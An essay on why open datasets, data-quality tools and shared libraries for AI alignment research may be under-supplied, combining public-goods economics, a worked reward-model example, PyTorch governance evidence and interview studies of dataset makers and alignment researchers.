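# Open Datasets and Data-Quality Tools as Under-supplied Public Goods in AI Alignment Research

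## The claim, and the datasets and tools it covers

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of it depends on resources that one group can make and every other group can use: datasets for training and testing models, programs for preparing those datasets and finding mistakes in them, and code libraries for running experiments. When their makers release them freely, economists call these resources public goods, because one person can use them without using them up and nobody can easily shut others out. Some researchers think alignment gets too few of them because producing them is poorly rewarded.

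Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher who has also sat on JTC21, the committee that writes technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, expressed this view in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use. Someone helping to build a market for funding public goods had asked whether AI development lacked any that the market would end up paying for. Holtman replied that the world invests too little in good public datasets for training and testing, and in public tools for preparing datasets and checking their quality. He also complained that everybody was working on open-source learning algorithms and almost nobody on open-source reward functions that try to capture human needs, laws or morality in any detail. Reward functions are rules that score an AI system's behaviour so that training can improve it.

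When asked which components were missing, he replied that he had no list, only an overall impression. He wrote that compiling one would be a research project in itself, and that other people would name different gaps. He was by then mostly a theorist and could not say what experimental groups needed most, though he had seen some of them remark on how long they spend building and maintaining their own infrastructure. He also cited a Google study of data work to show that others shared his view. The questioner leaned the other way. They saw economic reasons to expect gaps, but thought private firms seemed to release all the code anyone needed. They acknowledged that they might be seeing only what firms chose to release.

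The exchange probably dates from early 2022. Holtman linked to an October 2021 paper and had looked at the proposed market's website. In a comment on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a private funder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the people behind the site said they had just built a first version at the ETH Denver hackathon, held in February 2022. If the exchange does date from then, the claim predates ChatGPT and most of the public preference datasets now in use, so it may be out of date even if it was right when he made it.

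80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, took a similar view at about the same time. In 2022 it published a review recommending data collection for alignment as a career. It argued that many alignment proposals need a lot of high-quality data from people, and that few people are good at collecting it.

### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

Preference data consist of pairs of model answers, with a label on each pair recording which answer a person or another model judged better.

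Suppose a developer wants a chat model to handle medical questions carefully. The developer has the model write two answers to a prompt, such as "Is ibuprofen safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin?" Answer A warns of bleeding and tells the reader to ask a pharmacist, while answer B cheerfully but wrongly says the combination is safe. An annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up one entry in a preference dataset, which may hold many thousands of entries.

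The developer then uses the dataset to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number, *r*, as the score of an answer. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. If the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.7, the gap is 0.5. When the annotator correctly marks A, P is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47, and training widens the gap with a push proportional to 1 − 0.62, or 0.38. If the annotator clicks B by accident, the loss is about 0.97, and training narrows the gap with a push proportional to 0.62. So on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly, a wrong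 label pushes harder than a right one. Accidents in both directions partly cancel over many pairs. A habit that annotators share, such as preferring whichever answer sounds more confident, doesn't cancel, and the reward model learns it as though it were what people want.

Next the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chat model on the pairs directly, but they need the same labels. Finally the developer runs a benchmark, a test dataset with the code and rules that turn a model's answers into a score. If the training data included some of the test questions, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory and be a poor guide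 to how the model answers a new patient's question.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, and data-quality tools help prevent or find them. The term covers software that helps prepare a dataset as well as software that finds wrong labels, duplicates, leaks and other faults in an existing one. 80,000 Hours describes a surprising amount of unglamorous work in preparing a dataset: finding suitable contractors, training them, setting their pay, turning a researcher's needs into instructions that people won't misread, designing the screens they work on, and scheduling tasks that pass from one person to the next. Checking can begin during this work, for instance with a hierarchy of more and less trusted contractors. Once the labels are in, software can compare annotators, flag suspicious labels and search the training set for test questions.

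Alignment researchers also want many kinds of data besides preference pairs. The same review mentions data on how good a critique of an argument is, on how to break a hard question into easier ones, and on what tools for inspecting neural networks reveal, as well as inputs people wrote by hand to make a model misbehave.

Holtman's reward functions include more than reward models. A reward model gets its scores from labelled data, but a person can also write all or part of a scoring rule by hand. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Holtman gave the example of a penalty term that any developer could add to a system's reward function to make the system better aligned. He would want to publish it widely because it would be useful only if others adopted it. One objection is that once a scoring rule is public, people can write text that scores well without being honest or useful, much as they write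 web pages to rank well in search engines. A developer could partly address this by keeping a second rule private for testing.

### Three claims that evidence can test

Holtman's view includes a description and an explanation, and he made a related remark about software. Evidence about one of these may not settle the others.

The first part of the claim is descriptive, that the shared resources are scarce or poor. Evidence that researchers had looked for data on some important property and found nothing usable would support it. So would audits that found many wrong answers in the datasets people rely on. A wide range of accurate, open datasets covering the problems that alignment researchers work on would count against it. A large number of datasets would not be enough, because a hundred tests of whether a model refuses to help build a bomb are no use to someone who studies deception. Holtman's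 complaint was partly about quality. The fairness and cooperation benchmarks he had seen seemed too easy to him, and he wanted the field to retire a benchmark once scores on it stopped improving.

More supply isn't always better. A resource is under-supplied when people produce less of it, or a worse version of it, than its total value to all users would justify, and a dataset that also helps people build dangerous systems has less net value than its users' enthusiasm suggests. 80,000 Hours warned that data collection could make things worse if people handled it badly. In the comments on *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a designer of funding mechanisms went further and expected markets for public goods to aggravate the alignment problem on balance, since much of AI progress consists of knowledge and software that nobody can stop others from using. Holtman, replying to a different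 worry about publishing alignment research, thought it applied to only a small part of the field and saw no downside in publishing work on better reward functions. Whether a larger supply of ordinary preference labels would be better presumably depends on what models learn from them.

The explanation is that these resources are scarce or poor because they are public goods. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the usual reasoning in *We should talk less about public goods funding and more about open source funding* (2025). A project may be worth a great deal to a million people in total but so little to each that no single person has reason to pay for it. If this is right, alignment data should be better supplied where the maker can exclude outsiders and capture the benefit, as a company can with its own preference data, than where the maker gives everything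 away. Supply should also improve when one payer, such as a government or a foundation, acts for all the users.

The explanation would be weaker if firms supplied plenty of free resources for their own commercial reasons, or if the shortage persisted where money was available. Around the time of Holtman's remark, *being an individual alignment grantmaker* described alignment as a crowded space for donors. It also passed on a report that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, had promised another grant programme to "fund every single good AI-related proposal you get". If a good dataset proposal could have found a funder that easily, the shortage may have been of proposals, or of people able to carry them out. One funder's account doesn't establish that, and the market for grants has changed since. But it fits with 80,000 Hours' report that good staff are hard to find because people often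 think data collection is less glamorous than research.

The low-prestige and public-goods explanations partly overlap, though. If citations and jobs go to the people who use a clean dataset rather than to whoever cleaned it, the cleaner gives away something valuable and gets little back, in this case in reputation rather than money. But the two explanations imply different remedies, because a grant pays for labour but may do nothing for someone whose next employer counts papers.

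The claim about software is that alignment tools, mainly libraries for inspecting models and frameworks for running evaluations, lag behind general machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks. Holtman said only that open-source AI under-produced certain components that could matter for safety, so the comparison with general libraries is more specific than his point. Long delays before an alignment library works with new models would support the claim. So would projects that stall when one maintainer (someone who fixes faults, reviews contributions and adds support for new models) leaves, or several laboratories each writing the same experimental code. Alignment libraries that kept pace with new models and had several paid maintainers and many outside users would be evidence against it.

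A difference in staff size alone would be weak evidence of under-supply, because PyTorch has vastly more users than any tool for inspecting a model's internals, and a smaller user base justifies a smaller staff. To show under-supply, one would need to find that users lose more time to a tool's defects than fixing them would take.

### Missing, faulty, unmaintained or private

People who complain of a lack of data or tools may have quite different situations in mind, and these call for different remedies.

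| State of the resource | What a researcher finds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody seems to have made it | Making it |
| Faulty | A public resource with wrong labels, duplicates, leaked test items or a poor fit to the property in question | Checking and correcting it, or replacing it |
| Unmaintained | Something that once worked and no longer runs, or no longer suits current models | Paying a maintainer |
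| Private | A working resource that its owner keeps to itself | Access, or a public equivalent |

*Should we just be building more datasets?*, an essay from 2024 or later, describes a specific gap in the data for training and testing models that catch errors in other models' arguments. Several datasets of errors already existed, covering problems such as software bugs and false statements. But of those the author listed, only two marked the faulty step in a chain of reasoning from premises to conclusion, one in mathematics and the other in logic. A model might learn to find mistakes in algebra and still miss them in economics or philosophy, which is hard to check without step-by-step annotations in those subjects. The author also wanted business plans with hidden harms to outsiders, such as a plan to buy a quantity of a rare mineral that turns out to be close to the whole world's supply,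 harming cancer patients whose treatment depends on it. Writing such examples doesn't require access to an unreleased model, so their absence is stronger evidence of under-supply than the absence of a dataset that only a large laboratory could produce.

Faulty resources pose a different problem because people keep using them. The *‘ML dataset’ directory* on writer Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2025 analysis by Skarlinski and colleagues. According to its title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, are likely wrong. A count of existing benchmarks would still include this one, but a developer who used it to compare two models could pick the worse model.

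Software becomes less useful over time unless someone maintains it. The packages a library depends on may change, or researchers may stop using the models whose internal layout it was written for. An excellent library can be useless four years after its release, and a grant that paid only for the release will not have covered the upkeep.

Whether private resources are in short supply depends on who needs them. A company's preference data may serve its own alignment team well while an academic group has nothing comparable. Economists call such a resource a club good when many people can use it at once but its owner can exclude outsiders. Private data can also be of poor quality. The same directory lists a 2025 news report on how Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, struggled to contain spam from unqualified contributors while doing work for Google's Gemini models. Some resources are private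 for good reason, such as a held-out test set, whose items the owner keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. It would lose much of its value if published. Outsiders can use such a test if its owner lets them submit a model and returns a score.

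## Economic theory: why some shared software is paid for and shared alignment data is not

Something that many people can use at once is worth buying if its total value to all of them is more than its price, whereas something only one person will use must be worth more than its price to that person alone. Paul Samuelson worked out the mathematics in 1954, and economists call this rule for shared goods the Samuelson condition.

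The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* explain it with two roommates, Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat but buy their own chocolate and shoes. Each would give up some amount of other spending for one more square foot of flat. If the two amounts add up to more than the rent on a square foot, a bigger flat could leave both better off. If they add up to less, a smaller one could. So at the right size, for any number of users *n*:

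MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = c

Here MRS (the marginal rate of substitution) is the amount of other spending a user would give up for one more unit, and *c* is the cost of that unit.

In one of the notes' examples, each person gets a benefit of √Y from Y units, and each unit costs 1. The best amount for two people together is one unit, but either of them paying alone would buy only a quarter of a unit. For ten people, the best amount rises to 25 units, while someone paying alone would still buy a quarter. If Y counts thousands of preference pairs, a laboratory that considers only its own needs collects 250 pairs, when ten laboratories together would want 25,000. The size of the gap depends on the assumed square root, but the gap grows with the number of users whenever each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before.

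Many resources are indivisible, like a car that two people might share. If Vᵢ is the most that user i would pay and c is the car's price, buying the car can make everyone better off when V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ is greater than c. User i will buy it alone only if Vᵢ is greater than c.

Suppose a dataset of deceptive model answers, with every deception marked by hand, would cost $400,000 to make and would be worth $100,000 to each of ten research groups. Its total value would be $1 million, which is $600,000 more than its cost. But a group that paid for the whole dataset would lose $300,000, so no group pays for it.

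Suppose a library for running neural networks also costs 400,000, and is worth 600,000 to a company that sells chips, because customers buy more chips when good software runs on them. The company builds the library, gains 200,000 after costs and can let everyone else use it for free. If outsiders get another 300,000 of use from it, the library is worth 900,000 in total, less than the dataset. The library is built instead of the dataset because one user gets most of its value.

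The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues think powerful states might form such a group for AI safety, serving their own interests while also benefiting other countries. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to provide too little safety, because a company bears the cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits.

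### Pooling the money

The ten groups would all gain from splitting the cost equally, since each would pay 40,000 for a benefit of 100,000. But any one group would gain more if the other nine paid, and those nine could cover the cost at about 44,400 each.

Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (1998), in *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information*, review earlier work on all-or-nothing goods and report that voluntary payment can still succeed when everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. If the pledges only just cover the cost, a group that cuts its pledge stops the project and loses its own benefit.

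They then worked out what happens when two contributors each know only their own value. Take a dataset that costs 100,000 dollars and two laboratories, each of which might value it at anything from nothing to 100,000, with every amount equally likely. Pledges are refundable if the total falls short. In the equilibrium that Menezes and his co-authors derived, a laboratory that values the dataset at *v* pledges

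b(v) = 16,667 + v/2

as long as *v* is at least a third of the cost, and otherwise pledges nothing. If both laboratories value the dataset at 60,000, each pledges 46,667. The total is 6,667 short, and the dataset goes unmade although it is worth 120,000 to the two of them. By this formula the pledges cover the cost in only four out of every nine cases in which the dataset is worth making.

The outcome can be worse without refunds. Menezes and colleagues found that, for some costs and distributions of values, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. They point out that volunteers' labour can't be refunded. Datasets need a lot of labour, and a group that spends a month labelling answers can't recover that time if the joint project collapses.

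Uncertainty about the cost can also cause a pooled effort to fail. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, showed that such uncertainty often leaves the good under-provided in every equilibrium, sometimes even when the uncertainty is tiny. People who commission a dataset may well face this problem, since they can discover halfway through that annotators have misread the instructions.

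### Why firms pay for general libraries

In the LessWrong discussion where Holtman made his claim, the questioner wondered why private firms gave away so much AI code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Hypothesis, a free program for testing code, gave an economic explanation. Free software helps a firm hire and keep engineers who like good tools. It lets several firms share the cost of something they all need, such as LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers. It can also raise demand for the firm's other products. For example, free machine-learning software makes people want Nvidia's chips more, so economists call the two complements. Hatfield-Dodds thought these incentives were strong enough that volunteers couldn't keep up with corporate projects.

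Holtman added that a firm can also give away software more aggressively, to destroy an advantage that a competitor relies on. In his account, Facebook released its data-handling software and AI frameworks to attack Google, whose stated strategy depended on being better at big data and AI than anyone else. He cited no evidence of Facebook's intent. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that press releases celebrate the benefits to research while the commercial incentives often stay out of public view.

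Interviews support parts of this. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at MIT, concluded from case studies and interviews with 23 people that big companies fund open machine-learning software partly to help with recruitment and partly to make their existing products more valuable. They also list indirect control as a reason, such as influence over which chips PyTorch supports. Start-ups use free software to build a following they can later sell to. Hugging Face gave away a popular package for language models and became cash-flow positive in 2022 by charging companies for consulting and for training and running models.

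Firms' actions are better evidence of their motives than their own explanations. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) compares contributions to PyTorch before and after September 2022, when Meta handed control of it to the non-profit Linux Foundation. PyTorch was already free to use and modify, so the handover changed only who would decide its future. Participation by outside firms rose by about 25% after the handover.

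The rise in contributions came from chip makers. Application developers and cloud providers, who use PyTorch in their own products, contributed no more than before. Yue and Nagle think chip makers had feared what economists call hold-up. To make its chips run PyTorch well, a chip maker has to write code that is useless for anything else, and while Meta was in charge, it could have changed course and made that code worthless. The result remained when PyTorch was compared with TensorFlow, a rival library that Google controls, so an industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation.

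These findings fit a narrower version of the idea that firms pay for complements. Five of the six founding members that the Linux Foundation named for PyTorch's new governing board sell chips or rent out computing, so all five gain when more people use PyTorch. Yet only the chip makers contributed more, perhaps because only they needed code that nobody else would write. Between April 2020 and September 2023, Meta's employees made over 70% of the changes to PyTorch's code, while the 72 main outside firms that Yue and Nagle tracked made about 7%. Meta's participation fell after the handover, so the overall gain in contributors was small.

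### Which motives carry over to alignment

Cost-sharing is probably the reason for funding shared software that applies best to alignment research. Every lab that tests models needs code to send questions, collect answers and calculate scores, so a common evaluation framework could save all of them money.

The theory applies less well to data than to software. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compare two common jobs in machine learning. Training a neural network requires differentiating matrices, which takes many tedious steps that hardly change from one model to the next. This was among the first jobs that developers standardised. Handling a dataset takes only a few steps, but they vary widely between datasets, so a shared program saves each user less work. Labels may be even harder to share, because a laboratory that studies flattery might have little use for another's data on sabotage.

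Recruitment also looks like a weaker reason to share data than to share software. If data collection is as unglamorous as 80,000 Hours reported, a firm won't attract many engineers by publishing its annotation guidelines.

The complement motive has no obvious counterpart for much of alignment research, since a dataset of deceptive answers does little to increase chip sales. Some safety resources do have a natural sponsor. A company that sells monitoring services might release a free evaluation tool to attract customers, and any firm with a chatbot gains if data on abusive answers improve its product. Hatfield-Dodds had tried to turn a program called HypoFuzz into a commercial product to provide steady funding for Hypothesis. Such arrangements should work better for faults that annoy paying customers than for faults that matter only in future systems.

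Holtman's motive of undercutting a rival could encourage or discourage sharing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, suggests several reasons why a laboratory might keep safety methods to itself, including that corporate customers pay for reliability and that a laboratory ready for stricter rules before its competitors will gain from them. A laboratory with such a lead has reason to protect it, but a rival without one would have reason to undercut it by giving away an equivalent.

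Self-driving cars show what can happen once firms compete on safety. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found in *My Precious Crash Data* that the people they interviewed saw safety knowledge as a private source of competitive advantage. One described data as "the new gold". The records were also expensive to curate, and sharing them caused political trouble even inside a company. The comparison with language models is imperfect because a self-driving firm has to demonstrate safety before it can deploy its cars. Language model developers faced no such requirement when the essay on closed-door research came out, so their safety data may be worth less to them commercially and be easier to give away.

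The number of potential contributors also matters. *Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) models programmers deciding whether to write an improvement that everyone could then use. In the model, whether splitting software into modules leads to more development depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size. So a way of organising work that suits a library with thousands of contributors may not suit an alignment tool with a few dozen.

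### The neglected layer

Hatfield-Dodds agreed that, despite corporate motives, private contributions to open source fall far below the ideal level. He would spend the first few billion dollars on improving programming languages and on testing, debugging and verification, where the maker captures little of the value. Individuals and small teams mostly set the state of the art in these areas, he wrote, and funding could easily expand their work. He acknowledged a stake in this conclusion, and he offered no measurements.

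Data-quality tools seem to belong to the same layer. A program that finds wrong labels does for a dataset roughly what a testing tool does for code, and everyone who later uses the data benefits. But commercial teams also have duplicates and wrong labels in their data, so a general checking tool has many possible buyers outside alignment. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell noted in about 2022 that many start-ups were already working on data tools. They thought tools for very large datasets would probably stay proprietary, while some tools for small datasets would be free.

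In an essay urging the field to build more safety benchmarks, Isabella Duan gave several reasons besides money to expect too few of them. To test a model's honesty, someone first has to decide what it means for a model to believe something, then turn the answer into questions and scores. They also need access to models to judge how hard the questions should be, and enough standing that other laboratories will adopt the benchmark. Duan thought the cost of human labels mattered less, though it can be high when the labels have to come from lawyers or people in many countries.

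A shortage of skilled people doesn't by itself show under-supply in the economist's sense. If only a handful of people can build a good honesty benchmark, its value has to be weighed against whatever else they would have done with the time. Duan concedes that they might have been working on honesty itself, though she thinks that work needs a way to measure progress anyway.

Her points about incentives are closer to the public-goods explanation. Researchers usually advance their careers by competing on established problems. Building a new benchmark is risky, especially for a junior researcher, because a few benchmarks get most of the citations. Companies may avoid making tests that would make their own models look bad. Governments may want good benchmarks but lack the skill to build them.

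Suppose the 400,000-dollar dataset in the earlier example is a test, and three of the ten groups are companies that each expect to lose 50,000 dollars from the embarrassment of a poor score. The other seven groups together still value it at 700,000 dollars, so its net value to all ten is 550,000 dollars, still more than it costs to make. But the three companies, which probably have the most money and the best access to models, would now rather it didn't exist.

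### Tests that wear out, upkeep and side effects

The ten-group example assumed that using a dataset doesn't wear it out. This is roughly true of training data, since a thousand groups can train on the same preference pairs without making them less useful to anyone. An open test, however, loses its value through contamination, which happens when its questions end up in training data. Software that gathers web pages for training may pick them up by accident. An informative test score is therefore somewhat like fish in the ocean, which Blomquist and colleagues classify as a common good because nobody can easily keep others out, but one user's catch leaves less for the rest.

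This can change whether a test is worth making. Suppose each group's 100,000 comes from four years of use, at 25,000 a year. If the questions leak into every important model's training data after one year, the test is worth only 250,000 in total, less than its cost of 400,000. Keeping the questions private might preserve the other three years of value, but then the owner decides who can use the test. Researchers have documented such leaks. Duan adds that benchmarks also become less useful when models reach the top scores or when researchers understand the problem better, so paying for a test once may not be enough.

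Academic credit can motivate researchers to release a dataset but leave nobody to maintain it, because correcting labels three years later brings far fewer citations and job offers than the paper that announced the dataset. The same system can discourage people from writing software at all. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell recount that Travis Oliphant created NumPy, now one of the most widely used Python libraries, against the wishes of his advisers and peers at Brigham Young University. Similarly, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, researchers at companies may not write up engineering-heavy work because it doesn't seem novel enough.

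A shared resource's net value also depends on the harm it does to people who never use it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses preference labels to train models, began as an alignment technique. It also made chatbots commercially successful, and the profits paid for work on more capable models. If a preference dataset gave its ten users $1 million of benefit but did $700,000 of harm to everyone else by speeding up a dangerous AI race, its net value of $300,000 wouldn't cover its cost, and it would be better not to make it.

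Nobody knows how large such harms are, and the effect of human-feedback training is still disputed. But the concern applies to more than preference data. Duan notes that work on a truthfulness benchmark might make models more accurate in general, and that someone could use an honesty test to train a model to be as dishonest as possible. She suggests giving only trusted people access to tests with a high risk of misuse.

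Hatfield-Dodds thought that funding for public goods could run into the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many people can release something, whoever does is likely to be the person who most underestimates the harm. A dataset's effects spread beyond the people who release it, which leaves too few useful datasets but can also produce too many harmful ones. I expect this to matter more for data that make models generally more useful than for tests that only detect misbehaviour.

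### When laboratories do release safety work

Laboratories already give away some safety work, including work that was expensive to produce, which is the obvious objection to this argument. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published a large set of its human preference pairs. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists other releases, including Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to help train a model, and a roughly 100-page paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety. Most of its examples are papers, though, which don't necessarily come with data or code.

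Releases like these show that firms sometimes produce public goods. They are consistent with a laboratory making something for its own use and then deciding whether to share it. Suppose the 400,000-dollar dataset is worth 500,000 dollars to a laboratory for its own use, so the laboratory makes it. Preparing it for release would cost another 30,000 in staff time. If the release would bring 50,000 in reputation and recruitment, the laboratory shares the dataset. If it would bring only 10,000, a laboratory with nothing to hide from its rivals would still keep the dataset private, even though outsiders would have gained 900,000.

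The essay's author suspects that such mundane reasons explain most unpublished safety work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, while Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it published most of its research on extreme risks. Both could be right, since French-Owen was writing mainly about practical problems such as abuse and self-harm.

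Some people also provide public goods because they care about their users. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found that most key figures in open machine-learning software wanted to help other developers or to advance AI. A foundation that cares about all ten groups would value the dataset at the full million and could sensibly pay for it alone.

### Predictions

An explanation that allows for both release and secrecy could end up fitting anything, so it needs to make predictions that might fail.

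If the public-goods explanation is right, there should be many datasets about faults that embarrass companies today, such as offensive answers, and far fewer about deception or errors in long arguments. General tools for finding duplicates and wrong labels should be better maintained than checks that only alignment researchers need. New datasets should appear faster than anyone corrects the old ones, and datasets with well-known errors should stay in use for years. Laboratories should mostly release things they had already built for themselves, and several should be paying separately for nearly the same infrastructure.

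The explanation would be weaker if firms produced and maintained accurate datasets on deception that they had no commercial use for, or if the shortage persisted despite ample funding.

What happens when an alignment library's main sponsor steps back is a better test of under-supply than whether one organisation writes most of the code. Meta's employees wrote most of PyTorch, but chip makers did more for it after Meta gave up control, because their products depended on it. An alignment library should get similar help only if another firm's product depends on it.

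## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say they lack

The Google study that Holtman cited to show that others shared his view is probably *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021). Between May and July 2020, they held interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 people building AI systems for uses such as diagnosing cancer, detecting landslides and assessing loans. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

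The interviewers studied data cascades, in which a fault in the data causes further problems later in a project. One interviewee in India had worked on a model to predict where poachers would strike. Wildlife patrollers told the developers that the predictions were wrong, and the developers then found that their data lacked most poaching attacks. The patrols were already overstretched, so trusting the model could have sent them to the wrong places and left other areas unprotected. Forty-nine of the 53 interviewees (92%) described at least one cascade, and 24 described two or more in the same project. Some cascades took two or three years to discover.

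The most common kind of cascade, which affected 55% of interviewees, began when a model trained on clean data was used in messier real conditions, such as with a traffic camera that the weather had moved. Another kind, which affected 43%, arose because developers had to make decisions about data in fields they didn't know well, such as medicine. Incentives also contributed to poor data work, because papers about models brought citations and jobs, while hardly anyone noticed or rewarded improvements to data. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. University courses used small, clean datasets, so graduates had little idea how to build a dataset themselves, yet 74% of interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

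These answers support Holtman's complaint about quality better than they support the public-goods explanation. A team that collects data for its own model benefits from doing it carefully, so free-riding can't explain why it would be careless. Deadlines, poor training and low prestige explain it better. Another factor is that some of the harm from a mistake falls on patients or patrollers, who have no say in the budget.

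Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and professional networks, so the 92% isn't an estimate of how common cascades are in AI projects generally. The pandemic kept them from watching anyone at work, so they relied on what people told them. They also asked mainly about data, which leaves open whether bad data cause more trouble than bad code. Cascades that they traced to conflicting rewards, such as misaligned incentives, varied by region, affecting 8 of the 14 interviewees in Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. Much alignment research happens at well-funded American laboratories, where this cause may matter less.

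### People who made well-known datasets

Making a dataset for everyone might feel different from making one for a single project. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) wrote to 47 people who had made widely used datasets and interviewed the 18 who agreed. The interviews took place between July and September 2022 and usually lasted about an hour. Twelve of the 18 had worked at universities while building their datasets. The sample included makers of GLUE, a collection of language tests, and of Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that developers use to train language models.

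They, too, said that the field undervalues data work. They also lacked guidelines for shared problems such as checking quality and protecting privacy, so each team improvised. Some hadn't cleaned their data properly because it would have taken too much labour. One team, which filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, recruited mostly from its own computer science department. Only a quarter of the people in the resulting dataset were women, and the team couldn't afford to keep recruiting. An existing program for tracking body posture did worse on the women than on the men.

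Some of the obstacles had little to do with money. Zamir, who worked on two datasets for computer vision, said reviewers tend to reject papers that are frank about a dataset's flaws, because they copy the listed limitations into their reviews. This gives authors a reason to hide the flaws that later users most need to know about. A dataset can also be hard to correct after release, since other websites may keep distributing old copies that its makers don't control.

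Orr and Crawford chose many of their interviewees from the creators of the most cited datasets, so they mostly heard from people who had succeeded. People who gave up on a dataset for lack of money, or never started one, could say more about under-supply, but they are hard to find. The interviewees' work was also widely cited, which makes them a slightly odd source on the lack of academic credit. Several praised NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, for creating a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, so the rewards may already have been improving by 2022.

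### What slows alignment researchers down

Neither set of interviews was about alignment. In March 2022, a small group that wanted to build AI-powered tools for alignment researchers opened a survey about how those researchers worked, and 22 people responded. Their biggest bottlenecks included having too many papers to read, writing slowly, struggling to come up with ideas and debugging code. When working on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), one respondent spent 70–75% of the time coding and debugging.

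Data came up only occasionally. One respondent wanted better automation for experiments on people, including ways to build interfaces and pass labelling work between several workers. When the organisers asked what respondents would do with hundreds of copies of themselves, answers included creating large datasets and building open-source infrastructure for gathering human preferences, to speed up research on training models with human feedback.

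I wouldn't read much into how rarely data came up. Twenty-two volunteers are a small sample, and some did conceptual or mathematical work that needs no dataset. The organisers asked a lot about reading and writing because they hoped to speed up those tasks. They also used GPT-3, an early large language model, to help pick out the main points, and they didn't report how many people named each bottleneck. Still, the answers suggest that a better supply of data would help some alignment researchers a lot and others hardly at all.

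The organisers planned to share most of their tools only with alignment researchers, because they worried that anything that sped up alignment research would also speed up work on making AI more capable. They did publish a dataset of writing about alignment. Fear of misuse, not the cost of sharing, would have turned the tools from a possible public good into a club good.

People who build evaluations, or tests of what AI models can do or tend to do, wanted other things. *Which evals resources would be good?*, a discussion that probably dates from late 2024, opened with eight suggestions for growing the field and making it easier to join, none of which was a dataset. They included a list of open problems, a detailed guide to building evaluations, workshops, and more worked examples for Inspect, the evaluation framework that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains. The organiser thought that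 much of the skill existed only in the heads of professional evaluators and wanted, for instance, a video of someone spending an hour or two building an evaluation.

A written guide is close to a pure public good, and it is inexpensive to produce. The organiser estimated that $50,000 to $100,000 would fund the effort for a year, mostly through grants of $5,000 to $15,000 to people who would spend a few months writing materials. A single foundation could pay for all of it, so users would not need to pool money. The harder problem may be finding experienced evaluators with the time to write.

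Someone from a start-up that designs safety evaluations described a more specific need, a better agent. An agent here is the code that lets a model use tools and act over many steps, and evaluators need one to test whether a model can carry out a long task. A weak agent makes the model look less capable than it is. The start-up used the basic agent that comes with Inspect and thought its tests lost a lot of information as a result. It knew of a better one from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, but that agent belonged to a framework the start-up liked less, and nobody had adapted it for Inspect. Another person, who admitted to very little working knowledge of evaluations, asked for well-documented tools with sensible defaults.

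The organiser supplied a list before anyone else spoke, and only a handful of people replied. Their answers are useful examples of what people want, but they can't show how many evaluators want the same things.

For MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), interviewers asked 48 experts which projects would most improve humanity's prospects with advanced AI over the next two years if money and talent were unlimited. The experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office, several government AI safety institutes and elsewhere. They made 208 proposals in eight areas, including technical alignment research, international coordination and crisis preparation.

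The project summary doesn't give separate totals for data and software, though such totals would be weak evidence of under-supply anyway. Asking people to ignore money makes it harder to learn which projects are stalled for lack of funding. A proposal also doesn't account for what else its builders might do with their time. But MxSchons later shared the report with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders, so a good proposal for a shared dataset would at least have reached people who could fund it.

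### Two founders look for customers

In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates considered starting an organisation to supply alignment researchers with data made by people, especially people with unusual skills. The idea was among the winners of a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, and grants paid for the time they spent exploring it. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers and chose most of them because their work needed human data, which should have made demand easier to find.

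The two also asked concrete, factual questions where they could, because people tend to praise business ideas they would never pay for.

A member of the OpenAI team that made WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, estimated that the team had spent about 60% of its effort on data collection. Another researcher said their team had abandoned many projects because it couldn't get good enough human feedback, and that it would have paid about three times its current rate for much better data. This researcher had recently spent a month screening workers, rewriting instructions and preparing examples for quality checks, and thought an outside organisation might have cut that to as little as a day.

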